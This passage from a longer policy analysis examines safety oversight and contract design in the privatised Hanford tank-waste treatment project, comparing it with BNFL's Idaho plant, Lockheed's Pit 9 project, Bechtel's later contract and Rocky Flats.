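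The compensation rule affects how willing an official is to order a stop. In the invented plant from the previous section, each idle day cost the contractor $360,000. If a contractor that had kept to its contract could recover the full loss, a ten-day stop would cost the government $3.6 million. An official who suspected a fault but could not yet show a breach would have a reason to wait for better evidence.

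The Hanford rule could also make the contractor slower to act, because it would lose the $3.6 million if it halted voluntarily but might get the money back if it waited for an order and had not broken the contract. Without some compensation, however, investors in a private plant would bear the risk that their only customer could close it for a mistaken reason, and they would probably have asked for a higher price.

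At Savannah River, stopping work costs the government less, and an official on site can order it. But that official is also in charge of the contract and so has to consider cost and schedule. The Hanford design separated those duties, which made the overseer more independent but gave it narrower grounds for acting.

### Owning the waste but not the plant

The chemical industry has an established version of this relationship called toll-processing, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used as a comparison for Hanford. A company sends material to another firm to blend, mill or purify, and keeps ownership of it throughout. The supplier has to tell the processor about the material's hazards, and wants to know that the processor is competent, can meet its specifications and will deliver on time. The processor is responsible for operating safely and answers to the federal agencies for workplace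 safety and the environment. The supplier does not want responsibility for the processor's safety, even when their plants are next to each other, though the two may agree to help each other fight fires.

Under this division of labour, the processor has no excuse to blame the customer for an accident, and the customer doesn't have to learn how to run someone else's plant. It works partly because the customers, chemical suppliers, often use two or more processors and can manage without one of them. It also depends on regulators who have no interest in the product. At Hanford the department was the only customer, the landlord, the owner of the waste and the safety regulator. NRC staff expected it to take more interest in safety than a chemical supplier would, because the waste was unusual, other department facilities were close by, and the project was expensive and prominent.

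The department would also have supplied things the plant needed to be safe. Piper's report lists water for fighting fires and electricity that might power safety equipment. If the water supply failed during a fire, the contractor could fairly blame the government. The Unit therefore had to confirm that the plant's safety documents matched what the department and its other contractor would provide.

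### A leak, a worn pipe and a bad batch of glass

If an inspector finds a tank that is about to leak radioactive liquid into a room where people are working, a safety-only mandate is enough, because nobody could argue that the contractor is providing the required level of safety. The Department of Energy's *Office of Safety Regulation Position on New Safety Information and Back-fits* (2001) calls for prompt action against any immediate hazard. At Savannah River, an official can order such action verbally but must confirm the order in writing before leaving the site.

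Stopping the work may not be enough to make the plant safe, though. A tank that gives off hydrogen, for example, needs ventilation even when the plant is idle. At Savannah River, the site manager can direct everything the contractor does during an emergency. The Hanford safety clauses restated in the position paper include no such power. The Unit could have stopped the plant, but the contractor would have decided how to deal with the leak.

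A pipe that is slowly wearing thin is a harder case. If the approved standards set a minimum thickness and the pipe is below it, the contractor has broken the contract. The Unit can then order a stop, and the contractor cannot claim for the delay. If the standards set no minimum, or the pipe is still slightly above it, the Unit would have to ask for something new, such as a thicker pipe.

The department calls such a change a back-fit if it comes after the permission to build. If a back-fit would go beyond adequate safety, the 2001 policy requires it to improve safety substantially at a justifiable cost. The safety office must formally analyse the costs and benefits, partly using information from the contractor. Independent reviewers examine the office's recommendation, the manager of the waste programme decides, and the contracting officer issues an order that counts as a change to the contract.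 This process is reasonable for a single expensive modification, but it can work badly for many small ones.

To see why, suppose that the worn pipe adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. On average, that is a loss of

0.0001 × $2 billion = $200,000 a year

If replacing the pipe means a ten-day halt that costs $3.6 million, the change pays for itself only after 18 years. But if the plant has 20 faults like this one, and engineers could fix them all during the same ten days, the combined benefit would be $4 million a year and the halt would pay for itself within the first year. An overseer that had to justify each change separately would approve none of them. A manager with authority over daily operations could add the repairs to the next planned shutdown.

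What the overseer can do depends largely on how its mandate is worded. The Department of Energy's *River Corridor Closure Contract*, for later clean-up work at Hanford, allows work to be stopped when conditions could affect safe operation or seriously damage the facility if they continued. An overseer could use that wording to act on the pipe well before it leaked. The Savannah River clause is broader still, allowing a stop for any safety reason in the government's interest. Both clauses are limited to safety, health and the environment, but they let the overseer act before there is an emergency.

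The last case is a batch of glass that does not meet its specification. The contractor would normally stop on its own, since it earns nothing for rejected containers. It might carry on if it disputed the test results or hoped to persuade the department to accept the glass. Each bad container could then add to the waste the government has to reprocess. A safety regulator could not stop the plant for that reason alone.

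The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected the department to insist on a separate, non-safety power to stop work in this situation. The department might then review the contractor's technical methods before allowing it to process more waste. Similarly, under the Savannah River contract, stop-work orders for non-safety reasons go through a standard government clause. Having a separate power lets the customer protect its interest in the product without presenting a quality problem as a safety problem.

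Some problems concern both quality and safety. Glass might fail its specification because radioactive material dissolves out of it too easily. Workers at the plant would be no worse off, but people living near the disposal site could be at risk long after the plant had closed. The contractor could call this a quality dispute even though those residents would consider it a safety problem. An overseer with a safety-only mandate might have to show that the problem affects safety before it could intervene.

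### What the customer gives up

Managers who direct a plant every day learn which pumps are unreliable and which procedures the staff ignore. They can also correct small problems without proving that anyone has broken a rule. Under a safety-only mandate, the government loses much of this knowledge and has to rely on inspections, meetings and the contractor's reports, so it is likely to intervene later.

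The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that reviews safety at the department's defence nuclear sites, raised a related concern about Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The draft terms for a new contract to run the laboratory generally let the contractor decide how to carry out its programmes and limited how closely the government would oversee work at non-nuclear facilities. In a letter for the board, Conway (2004) called the limits on inspection and oversight "unnecessary and ill-advised". He asked, for example, how the government would classify the laboratory's fire station, which could fall partly into both the nuclear and non-nuclear categories.

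The board also objected to a clause that let the contractor propose its own alternative to a department safety requirement. The contracting officer could approve the proposal without consulting any technical expert. Conway called this a "back door" for eroding safety requirements after the government awarded the contract. The board had objected to an identical clause in draft terms for clean-up work in Idaho, and the department had removed it.

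Conway argued mainly that the government can delegate responsibility for safety but can never give it up. He based this partly on the government's ownership of the facilities, which would not have been true of the privatised plant at Hanford. But he also relied on the department's legal duty to protect health, which does not depend on who owns the building. The board's criticism is strongest against limits on what the government may inspect. The Hanford contract shows that a customer can stop directing the work and still send inspectors anywhere in the plant. A fixed price is a good reason for the customer to give the contractor fewer instructions, but a much weaker reason to know less about its work.

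A regulator with a safety-only mandate should also have no production target to meet. At Hanford this was only partly true. The department could face fines and lawsuits if it missed the clean-up deadlines in its legal agreement with Washington State and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that a regulator working under the department's contract had an incentive to avoid undue delay to the schedule, even while it tried to remain independent. The NRC itself would have had no stake in the deadlines.

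## What happened when Hanford's tank waste clean-up was privatised?

The Department of Energy ended the privatisation in May 2000, before construction had started, after the price had risen to about $15 billion. Its new safety regulator therefore never oversaw a working plant, and there is no accident record. But the project shows how much it cost to hand the risks to a contractor, and how a regulator with wide powers on paper used them while the contractor was designing the plant.

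More than 40 years of processing spent nuclear fuel had left about 54 million gallons of waste in 177 underground tanks at the site, and some 67 of the tanks had leaked. According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1998), more than a million gallons had escaped into the soil, and some had reached the groundwater and threatened the nearby Columbia River. *NRC Involvement with the Tank Waste Remediation System-Privatization (TWRS-P) at Hanford* (Murray, Comfort and Tokar, 2001) compared the planned treatment plant with a power reactor. The plant would handle similar amounts of radioactive caesium and strontium, but much of this material would be in solution, which can spread far more easily than a reactor's solid ceramic fuel.

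In 1992 the department expected the whole clean-up to cost $40 billion and take 45 years. In *The Evolution of Privatization at Hanford's Tank Waste Treatment Complex*, Brown, Holbrook and Taylor (2001) gave the department's own account of why it turned to private companies. Competition and a sensible division of risk had saved the government about 30% in other cases, and officials hoped for similar savings at Hanford.

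### From two pilot plants to one large one

Under the 1996 plan, two companies would each build a small, temporary plant. The two plants would treat at least 6% of the waste by 2007, for about $3.2 billion, and companies would then compete to treat the rest. The department gave two teams $27 million each to develop their designs. Lockheed Martin led one team, and BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, led the other.

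The plan had two safeguards, both of which were gone by August 1998. Competition was supposed to keep the price down, and the small plants were supposed to show whether the processes worked on real Hanford waste before anyone built a big one.

The department dropped Lockheed in May 1998 because its processes were largely unproven. BNFL's were better developed, but its safety case was no stronger. The department's reviewers left Lockheed with 37 open safety issues and BNFL with 90. They concluded that none of the 90 would prevent approval on its own, but they found it hard to agree on whether some of BNFL's approaches were viable. The manager of the Regulatory Unit, the department's safety office for the plant, told GAO that BNFL's documents were of "poor" quality. He said the same of the next set, which BNFL submitted in August and then withdrew. BNFL blamed most of the problems on the early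 stage of the design and promised to assign many more people to safety. The department signed the new contract with BNFL in August.

The plans for temporary plants were dropped because both companies decided that a building meant to last about ten years could not meet the safety requirements efficiently, and because the department doubted that private investors would finance a plant with such a short life. BNFL was instead to build a permanent plant that could run for at least 30 years, and to treat at least 10% of the waste by 2017. The target price was $6.9 billion, and the department expected to spend another $2 billion on supporting work.

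The larger plant would treat more waste, but the cost of treating each tonne nearly doubled, from about $0.76 million to $1.5 million. Much of the increase came from private finance. Construction would cost nearly $1 billion more than under the old plan, while payments to lenders and investors would rise by more than $2 billion because they would wait longer for their money.

NRC staff regretted the loss of the pilot plants. Engineers at two earlier American plants that turn radioactive waste into glass, in South Carolina and New York, had spent several years testing the furnaces and running pilot equipment. BNFL's furnaces would have been the world's largest for this purpose. The total volume of BNFL's tanks grew from about 300,000 gallons in the first design to nearly two million.

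Neither side was ready to fix a price in 1998, so the contract began with a two-year design phase. The department would pay BNFL a fee for this phase, which it valued at about $350 million. It would pay per unit of treated waste only once the plant was running, in 2007 at the earliest. The department therefore never paid BNFL the unit price that was meant to be central to the arrangement.

### What it costs to hand over a risk

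During the 1998 negotiations, officials simulated more than 30 ways of dividing five risks between the department and BNFL. The risks were inflation, interest rates, environmental permits, the development of the technology, and the performance of the finished plant. Brown and colleagues published the results for four cases, in 1997 dollars:

| Case | How the risks are divided | Expected cost to the department | Variability of that cost |
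|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk on the department | The department carries the first four risks and most of the performance risk | $7.5 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Most risk on BNFL | BNFL carries the first four risks and most of the performance risk | $12.7 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Everything shared | The two sides share all five | $10.4 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Lowest cost | The department carries inflation and most of the technology and performance risks; the two sides share the others | $7.4 billion | $0.89 billion |

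With most of the risk on BNFL, the department would have known almost exactly what it would pay. But compared with the lowest-cost case, this arrangement added $5.3 billion to the expected cost and removed only about $0.8 billion of variability.

If the variability figures are standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, the department could have had very bad luck in the lowest-cost case and still come out ahead. A cost three standard deviations above the average would have been

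$7.4 billion + 3 × $0.89 billion ≈ $10.1 billion

This is still $2.6 billion less than the expected cost if BNFL carried most of the risk. If the simulation had the size of the risks about right, the department would have paid BNFL more to take on the risk than almost any loss it could expect from keeping it.

A company charges heavily for risks it cannot control. BNFL could not control inflation, and a few years of high inflation could have ruined it, whereas the federal government could absorb the loss. It made sense for the department to keep the inflation risk.

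The technology and performance risks are different, because BNFL's own work would affect whether the process succeeded. Leaving them with the contractor was the main point of privatisation, since a company that loses money when its plant fails has a reason to design it well. Yet in the lowest-cost case the department took back most of both risks. The simulation suggests that the department would have struggled to get a contract that was cheap and also gave BNFL strong incentives.

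The department also took on much of the risk of the loans. Lenders had said BNFL could not borrow at an affordable rate without government help, so the department agreed to repay most of the debt if BNFL defaulted and the contract ended. BNFL's project manager told GAO this could cost up to $3 billion. The department would pay only after BNFL's equity, insurance and guarantees had run out. But BNFL Inc. was legally separate from its British parent, and GAO warned that lenders might be unable to recover anything from it.

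This promise probably gave the lenders less reason to check the plant and insist on precautions, since the government would repay much of the debt anyway. BNFL itself planned to invest $300 million to $500 million in a project with a target price of $6.9 billion.

GAO was also sceptical of the savings. In July 1998 the department told Congress that its approach would save between 26% and 36% compared with older kinds of contract, but its supporting documents gave a range that started at 10%. For one comparison, officials had assumed that costs would grow by 68% under cost reimbursement and not at all under a fixed price. However, a 1993 study of the department's clean-up contracts had found that cost-reimbursement contracts overran their estimates by 35% and fixed-price contracts by almost 75%, the latter mostly because the department had used them for poorly defined projects. BNFL's price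 was also not entirely fixed, since at least 15 kinds of event, such as a change in regulations or a late delivery of waste, could raise the cost or extend the schedule.

### How the price doubled in three months

In 1998 BNFL said it was 90% confident of keeping the cost below $6.9 billion. T.J. Glauthier, the deputy energy secretary, told Congress in June 2000 how that estimate had failed (House Committee on Commerce, *DOE's Fixed-Price Cleanup Contracts*, 2000).

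| Date | Plan or estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Two small, temporary plants | $3.2 billion |
| August 1998 | Target for one permanent plant | $6.9 billion |
| February 2000 | BNFL's estimate | About $8 billion |
| Early April 2000 | BNFL's revised estimate | About $13 billion |
| 24 April 2000 | BNFL's formal bid | $15.2 billion |

The department decided to end the contract on 8 May. Its main reason was the price, but it also had doubts about BNFL's management and its approach to safety and quality.

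Glauthier blamed BNFL's unwillingness to accept the financial risks that both sides had originally planned for it to carry. BNFL had added large contingencies to cover things that might go wrong. The department's own estimate for comparable work was about 30% lower than BNFL's. A 30% cut to the whole bid would have brought the price to about $10.6 billion, still far above the 1998 target, so BNFL's caution explains only part of the increase.

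The design was also only 13% to 15% complete when BNFL named its price, though the department had planned for about 30%. A company that has not yet designed most of a plant has to guess at much of its cost, and under a fixed price it guesses high because it must pay for any overrun. By then BNFL had no competitor to undercut it. The department later concluded that it should have negotiated the price while it still had two bidders.

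Members of Congress thought the department should have seen the increase coming. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the committee, said proper oversight would have ended the contract much earlier. Richard Burr did not believe Hanford officials had been surprised. Glauthier replied that BNFL had given no sign of an increase on this scale until about three weeks before the bid. He added that the department had learned from an earlier failure in Idaho and had divided the contract into stages so that it could leave at this point.

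Gary Jones of GAO told the hearing that the three complex clean-up projects it had examined, including Hanford, might not have been good candidates for a fixed price. She added that none of the department's privatised clean-up projects had yet obtained commercial finance, although some contractors had used their own money. Brown and colleagues wrote that the markets had "enthusiastically embraced" the project, but they were describing preliminary meetings with banks, held after the government had agreed to back much of the debt.

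### The regulator's place in the department

The NRC had a particular interest in how the Regulatory Unit worked because it might one day take over the Unit's job. Its staff attended the Unit's meetings, joined its inspections and reviewed BNFL's documents. They knew the project well, but they were comparing someone else's method with their own, so their verdict deserves slightly less weight. They made four main criticisms: cost and schedule influenced the regulator, the safety documents fell behind the design, the safety requirements had no fixed minimum, and the department made little use of NRC rules.

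The first criticism was that the Unit was not independent enough of the project's managers. In December 1998 the department created a separate office to run the tank-waste project and manage BNFL's contract. That office and the Unit belonged to the same division, and NRC staff thought some influence was unavoidable. BNFL seemed more attentive to the project managers than to the regulator. People at meetings often brought up "return on investment" and "impact to schedule" when discussing safety equipment.

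The Unit typically allowed only two or three weeks to review a submission of several volumes. In 1998 it spent two weeks on BNFL's first assessment of the plant's safety, and did not appear to consider the comments that NRC staff sent afterwards.

BNFL's fixed-price proposal of April 2000 included some 25,000 pages on design and safety. The Unit reviewed them for about three weeks and sent the project office a four-page letter. Its staff would have had to read roughly 1,700 pages every working day to finish them all in that time.

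This example is weaker evidence of haste than it sounds, because BNFL had not written the proposal as a safety document and the Unit was reviewing it as a favour to the project office. The Unit's staff still found serious gaps. BNFL had not said, for instance, what materials it would use for most of the equipment, or explained how the plant would behave during start-up, shutdown or a fault. The Unit sent BNFL a more detailed report in June. The Unit's two-week reviews of documents written specifically for the regulator are better evidence that it rushed.

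Two outside groups had already assessed the Unit and reached different conclusions. In 1998 a team from the department's safety office in Washington warned that schedule pressure could make reviewers less thorough and give the public the impression that production came first. The Unit accepted every weakness the team identified except this one. It replied that the revised contract protected both sides if a review took longer than planned.

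In 1999 a panel of three experts called the Unit's performance exemplary. The panel advised the manager the Unit reported to, and it had interviewed four senior officials from the department and BNFL but nobody from the NRC. It also concluded that NRC staff had found no significant difference between the safety requirements the two regulators would impose, only a difference in approach. That is a fair challenge to the NRC's view. But most of the NRC's complaints were about whether the Unit enforced its requirements, and interviewing a few senior officials is a poor way to find that out.

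### The inspection that BNFL would have failed

BNFL could change the design only if it stayed within its approved safety documents, known as the authorization basis, or asked the Unit to approve a revision.

For about two years, BNFL's designers and safety analysts worked largely apart. The designers changed basic features of the plant, but BNFL submitted few requests to update the safety documents, so a safety analysis could be correct for an outdated design.

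The Unit planned to inspect the design process in the spring of 1999, but postponed and then cancelled the inspection because it expected BNFL to do badly. Its inspectors did not examine the process until January 2000, when they found that BNFL had not followed its own procedures and that its quality-assurance staff were not checking the design effectively. In March the Unit issued a formal notice requiring BNFL to correct the problem.

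The notice came too late to make much difference, 19 months after the design phase began and about a month before BNFL submitted its price. BNFL then sent in many requests to update the safety documents. After the department ended the contract, the Unit approved changes that BNFL had made to fundamental parts of the design about 18 months earlier. NRC staff thought their own agency would probably not have called off an inspection of a company it knew was breaking the rules.

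The Unit carried out 13 inspections in 20 months and held monthly meetings with BNFL on safety topics, partly to make up for the few safety documents the contract required. But these meetings were a weak substitute for inspections. BNFL often handed out its slides as the meeting began, so nobody could study them first. The Unit also recorded some issues as closed when BNFL had only agreed on how to approach them.

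This case is direct evidence of how well a safety-only mandate works. The Unit had the right to enter, inspect and stop the work, and it knew where the problem was, but it was unwilling to make a finding that would have disrupted the project.

### Standards with no minimum

NRC staff objected that BNFL was proposing standards for its own plant without a fixed set of minimum requirements. Repeated rounds of hazard analysis could therefore remove precautions without anyone deciding to make the plant less safe.

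Suppose, for example, that engineers estimate that a leak from a certain tank would expose a worker to 30 units of radiation, and that anything above 25 requires a backup ventilation system. They then notice that the estimate assumes unusually concentrated waste, so they recalculate with an average concentration and get 20. They move the leak into a less serious category and remove the backup system from the design. In the next round, they concentrate on the hazards still in the most serious category. If the department later asks for the plant to handle twice as much waste, the true exposure from the leak might be 40, but nobody has a reason to recheck it.

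BNFL based many of its analyses for Hanford on average conditions, and the documents described plants with one, two or four times the basic flow of waste without clearly explaining why. NRC staff found no sign that the safety analyses had taken the higher flows into account. This worried them most because the design was at an early stage, when engineers normally allow larger margins for what they do not yet know.

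The Unit had numerical goals, including a risk to workers of about one in 100,000 a year, roughly comparable to the NRC's policy. But BNFL's analysis of one accident, a release of toxic gas from a furnace, implied a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, a hundred times higher. The department could also keep its estimates of harm to the public low by assuming the nearest person was at the site boundary, 12 kilometres away.

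The NRC's staff analysed a generic plant of this kind and found that several serious accidents could have a risk of between one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year if nobody took steps to prevent them. They thought standard equipment, such as high-efficiency air filters, could reduce the risk to about two in a million. They had some doubts about the area around the furnaces, which might need new methods. They criticised the department's process because it did not guarantee that BNFL would include the standard equipment.

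The NRC had written a guide to reviewing this particular plant, which could have given the department a minimum standard, but the department chose not to use it. NRC staff also noted that the Unit spent about half its budget on subcontractors, who played a large part in the reviews and wrote some of the guidance. Few people on the government side seemed to have experience of designing or regulating a completely new plant. Depending on others to identify problems makes it harder for an office to challenge a contractor. Still, buying in expertise is sensible for a small office with a single plant to regulate, and the NRC itself used an outside research centre.

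### The department's account

Brown and colleagues judged the design much more favourably. They called it sound and robust, and said the department and several independent reviews had found it met the safety requirements. BNFL had tested its process on real waste from several tanks. The process removed about 20 times as much caesium as the contract required, seven times as much of the heavy radioactive elements such as plutonium, and four times as much strontium. The glass easily met the durability requirements.

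These results are good evidence that the chemistry worked, but they do not address the NRC's criticisms, which were mostly about what would happen if a tank leaked, a furnace failed or hydrogen built up. A process that makes excellent glass in a laboratory can still need a great deal of safety equipment at full scale. About 85% of the design was unfinished, including much of that equipment.

The two accounts also differ on whether BNFL was too cautious. The NRC wanted larger safety margins, whereas the department thought that BNFL had made some of the equipment too big and described its business approach as "unacceptably conservative". That complaint was about the price, and BNFL could well have been too cautious financially without being cautious enough about the plant's safety. A company that expects to pay for overruns has good reason to add a contingency to its price, but doing so does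 not make the plant safer.

The department agreed with its critics on one important point. Brown and colleagues admitted that officials had sometimes encouraged BNFL to change the design before anyone had considered the effect on safety. Their remedy was a "closer coupling" between the regulator and the project, with the regulator remaining independent.

If the Unit had learned about each proposed change early and could have held it back until the safety analysis was ready, the documents would have kept up with the design. But the NRC thought the Unit was already too close to the project. Inviting it to more of the project's meetings, without giving it a clear point at which to say no, could have made that worse.

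The department drew several other lessons. Its managers had disagreed about how complete a design must be before a price can be fixed. Those used to fixed-price work thought 30% was enough, while those used to cost reimbursement wanted 60%. Brown and colleagues also thought the contract should have made clear that the government would own the design if the project ended early.

### What the unit price caused, and what it did not

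The unit price cannot have led BNFL to neglect safety for the sake of output, because BNFL never produced any. Its effects came earlier, through BNFL's need to raise private money. That need gave BNFL a reason to load its bid with contingencies and helped to rule out the pilot plants. Lenders also would not commit until BNFL had its final environmental permits, so BNFL prepared the applications before the design was advanced enough to support them.

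If the plant had been built, some of the agreed terms would have eased the pressure to keep it running. BNFL could have earned credit for treating waste above its basic quota and used that credit later when the plant was shut down. A manager with enough credit could then have stopped for repairs without missing the quota. This resembles the multi-year averaging that NRC staff had recommended for power reactors, but it was never tested at Hanford.

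The pressure to go faster came instead from the department's legal agreement on the clean-up, which required it to turn all the tank waste into glass by 2028. BNFL's plant would have treated only half of it by about 2050, so the department needed at least four times the capacity, and officials kept asking for a bigger and faster plant. They would have asked the same of a contractor whose costs were reimbursed. The two pressures overlapped, though, because the deadline for BNFL's fixed price also set the pace of the design work.

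The cancelled inspection is the hardest event to blame on the unit price. The officials who cancelled it worked for the government, and BNFL did not pay them, could not replace them and had no say over their careers. By the usual tests of an auditee-pays arrangement, they were independent of BNFL, but they were not independent of the department, which badly wanted the project to succeed. NRC staff attributed the decision to the Unit's fear of a bad result and the wide discretion its flexible rules allowed. It is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the schedule lay behind that fear.

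The changes that followed also suggest that the form of payment was not the regulator's main problem. The department replaced the fixed price with a plan to reimburse the next contractor's costs and add incentives. According to the NRC, the department offered bidders a reward of 20% to 30% for cost savings and mentioned none for safety. It dropped any timetable for handing regulation over to the NRC. By December 2000 it had also moved the Regulatory Unit into the office that managed the project, so the regulator reported to the people whose schedule it might have to delay.

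## Did other nuclear clean-up contracts turn out differently?

BNFL never treated any waste at Hanford, so its contract there cannot show how a private plant performs once it is running. Other clean-up contracts are more informative, and comparing them helps separate the effects of ownership and payment from the difficulty of the job. BNFL worked in Idaho on similar terms but with a more familiar process, and Bechtel took over the Hanford job on very different terms.

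| Project and contractor | Who owned the plant | How the government paid | Who oversaw safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford tank waste, BNFL | Contractor | Price per unit of treated waste | The department's Regulatory Unit | The department ended the contract during design |
| Idaho mixed waste, BNFL | Contractor | Price per cubic metre of treated waste | The department, with state and federal environmental permits | BNFL built and opened the plant; the government bought it in 2005 |
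| Idaho Pit 9, Lockheed Martin | Contractor | Fixed price, with some payments during construction | The department | The department ended the contract, and the two sides went to court |
| Hanford tank waste, Bechtel | Government | Costs plus incentive fees | The department, with advice from the Safety Board | The Board found a flawed safety culture in 2011 |
| Rocky Flats, Kaiser-Hill | Government | Costs plus an incentive fee | The department, with advice from the Safety Board | The contractor finished more than a year early |

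### A private plant that opened in Idaho

The Department of Energy's laboratory in Idaho had about 65,000 cubic metres of waste in drums and boxes. Most of it came from Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, and consisted of debris and sludge containing plutonium and hazardous chemicals. The department had promised the state to remove the waste by the end of 2018. In late 1996 it hired BNFL to finance, build, own and run a plant that would prepare the waste for disposal in New Mexico.

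GAO's *DOE's Advanced Mixed Waste Treatment Project* (2000) gives the total price of BNFL's contract as $876 million. BNFL would receive $16.3 million for design work and permits, then nothing while it built and tested the plant. Once the plant was running, the department would pay $4,468 for each cubic metre of treated waste. It would add $22,776 for each of the first 25,000 cubic metres, so that BNFL could recover the $569 million it expected to spend on construction and testing. About half of that sum was for financing.

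The extra payment made idle time much more expensive at first. The plant could treat about 7,000 cubic metres a year, or roughly 19 a day. In the early years, a day's halt would therefore hold up about

19 × ($4,468 + $22,776) ≈ $520,000

in payments. After the first 25,000 cubic metres, it would hold up only about $85,000. BNFL would still get the money eventually, because the amount of waste was fixed, so a halt would cost it less than these figures suggest. But the pressure to keep running would have been strongest in the first three or four years, when the staff had the least experience of the plant. Holmes and Robbins (2004), in *Progress at the Advanced Mixed Waste Treatment Project*, wrote on BNFL's behalf that payment by volume motivated the company to finish as soon as possible and so reduce its operating costs.

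The project soon fell behind. BNFL had allowed about a year for regulators to review its permit applications, although state officials had warned that a hazardous-waste permit could take three to five years. The department accepted this schedule because it doubted that Idaho would renegotiate the deadlines the two had agreed on. The department later estimated that the delay could add $44 million to the price. Then two campaign groups sued over BNFL's plan to burn part of the waste, and in March 2000 the department agreed to put the incinerator on hold and look for alternatives.

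BNFL nevertheless finished construction in December 2002 and began treating waste in August 2004. The process had become simpler by then, as most of the waste only needed crushing, which BNFL already did with plutonium-contaminated waste at Sellafield in Britain. Holmes and Robbins thought the project suited privatisation for this reason, and warned that a first-of-a-kind plant would be riskier. BNFL had similar terms at Hanford but faced a much harder technical problem there, with unusually large glass furnaces.

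### Who paid for the losses

The Idaho plant worked, but BNFL lost money on it. Dobson, Harrop and Holmes (2006) gave the contractor's explanation in *Advanced Mixed Waste Treatment Project, Design, Construction and Start-up*. Without the incinerator, BNFL could no longer reduce the sludge to a uniform ash, so its staff had to test and certify it almost drum by drum. This took far more labour and equipment than they had expected. The contract did not let BNFL renegotiate its unit price until it had shipped 25,000 cubic metres, which it expected to do in about 2008.

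The contract also required BNFL to reduce the waste's volume by 65%. When the company struggled to meet an early shipping target, it could not send some of the debris uncrushed, because it would then have missed the volume requirement. Dobson and colleagues concluded that the fixed terms had made both sides less flexible.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, BNFL prepared for losses of more than $800 million on this contract and another at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy agreed to buy the Idaho plant for $500 million to $550 million and took control on 1 May 2005. BNFL would not be exposed to further losses, and a different contractor would run the plant.

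The fixed price protected the department from some of the cost during construction. The British government owned BNFL's parent company, so British taxpayers ultimately backed the private investor. At the handover, just as regular production was beginning, the department lost the fixed price for treating the rest of the waste. BNFL had by then shipped only about 620 of the 65,000 cubic metres, or 1%.

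### How safe was the Idaho plant?

Dobson and colleagues reported that in nine years of construction, testing and operation, only one accident had caused anyone to miss work. They put the rate of recordable injuries at 0.9, which by the usual American measure means about one injury a year for every 100 full-time workers. No worker had radioactive contamination on their skin, and every radiation dose was below 10% of the federal limit.

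The contractor reported these figures itself, and most of them measure everyday injuries and exposures rather than the chance of a serious accident. BNFL handled radioactive waste at the site for about two years but ran the main treatment plant for only nine months. That is too short to learn much about how a unit price affects maintenance, because neglected equipment can take years to fail.

There was at least one warning, in 2003, when gas ignited as workers vented a bulging drum. The workers were using a remote device from behind a shield, and Holmes and Robbins reported no injuries or spread of contamination. They described the resulting changes, such as grounding the drum and equipment to prevent sparks, as minor. Dobson and colleagues mention a very small fire during the same kind of operation, possibly the same event, but say it led to significant changes in design and procedure. Either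 way, BNFL had put distance and a shield between its workers and the hazard before the fire.

The sale may also have helped, because the department would only buy the plant if it was fully operational and free from significant defects. This gave BNFL a strong financial reason to keep it in good condition until the end. But the sale also made key staff uncertain about their future, which led them to leave, and BNFL found it hard to replace supervisors while it was increasing production.

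### Pit 9

Lockheed Martin's project at Pit 9, also in Idaho, went much worse. The company agreed in October 1994 to treat 250,000 cubic feet of buried waste and contaminated soil for $200 million. It was supposed to start in August 1996 and finish by February 1999.

Jones (2000) reported in *Observations on DOE's Privatization Initiative for Complex Cleanup Projects* that Lockheed changed the design of its chemical treatment system after it had begun constructing the building, and that the system eventually no longer fitted inside. The department could not ensure that Lockheed was dealing with significant design, safety and performance problems, and it ended the contract in June 1998.

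After the contract ended, the government and Lockheed still disagreed over who should pay. The government had already paid Lockheed $54 million and was trying to recover it in court, while Lockheed wanted another $271 million. If Lockheed had won everything it asked for, the government would have paid $325 million for a failed project originally priced at $200 million. By mid-2000 officials could not say how much of the cost each side would bear, even though the contract had appeared to put the risk on Lockheed.

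### When fixed prices work

Jones compared these projects with the federal government's guidelines on purchasing, which favour a fixed price under five conditions:

1. Both sides can define the work clearly.
2. The work is unlikely to change much.
3. The technology is proven.
4. There is enough information to judge a fair price.
5. The two sides divide the risks appropriately.

Washing contaminated work clothes is well suited to a fixed-price contract because the job is familiar and changes little, and the Department of Energy can easily check whether the clothes are clean. The department used fixed-price laundry contracts at Idaho and Hanford and saved several million dollars a year.

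Fixed-price contracts suited the three complex projects that Jones examined much less well. The Idaho mixed-waste plant had a proven crushing process, but a lawsuit changed how BNFL would treat nearly a quarter of the waste. The designs at Pit 9 and Hanford changed fundamentally after the contracts began. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which also cleans up hazardous sites, advised its staff that fixed prices were not the best choice for complex radioactive projects, because the amount of contamination may be unknown until work starts.

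By June 2000 the Department of Energy had approved eight privatised projects to build and operate treatment or storage facilities, but none was treating or storing waste yet. The department had ended two of the contracts, cancelled another project and moved a fourth to government finance. The remaining four had not started construction.

Jones pointed out that the department's conventional projects had suffered similar delays and cost overruns, often because officials supervised them poorly. The Government Accountability Office did not conclude that the older contracts were better, and their record makes it difficult to blame the fixed price for everything that went wrong.

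### Bechtel at Hanford

After BNFL's contract ended, the department hired Bechtel to design and build the tank-waste plant at Hanford. The government would own the plant, reimburse Bechtel's costs and pay it incentive fees. If private ownership and unit pricing had been the main sources of pressure on safety, the new arrangement should have eased that pressure.

The first sign of trouble came in 2003, when the department's own Hanford office was considering a proposal to let Bechtel change the codes and standards behind the plant's safety requirements without prior approval. Bechtel could also have changed safety controls during construction and early testing, as long as the changes did not broadly affect the main safety documents. The office would have received annual updates and kept the right to reverse a change.

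The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) told the office that this was an inappropriate power to delegate, and that early involvement in choosing safety controls was particularly useful on a project whose stages were so closely linked. Bechtel might build a change during the year before an official read about it, and reversing it could then mean tearing out new equipment at the government's expense. The 2003 proposal would have permitted some of the same lag that had occurred under BNFL's contract, when the safety documents fell behind the design because the company broke its own procedures.

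### The engineer in the basement

Walter Tamosaitis was an engineering manager at the plant, employed by URS, one of Bechtel's subcontractors. At a managers' meeting on 1 July 2010, he questioned whether the plant's tanks would mix the waste properly and whether the project had good technical reasons for declaring that problem solved. Managers removed him from the project the next day. Almost a year later, he was in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work.

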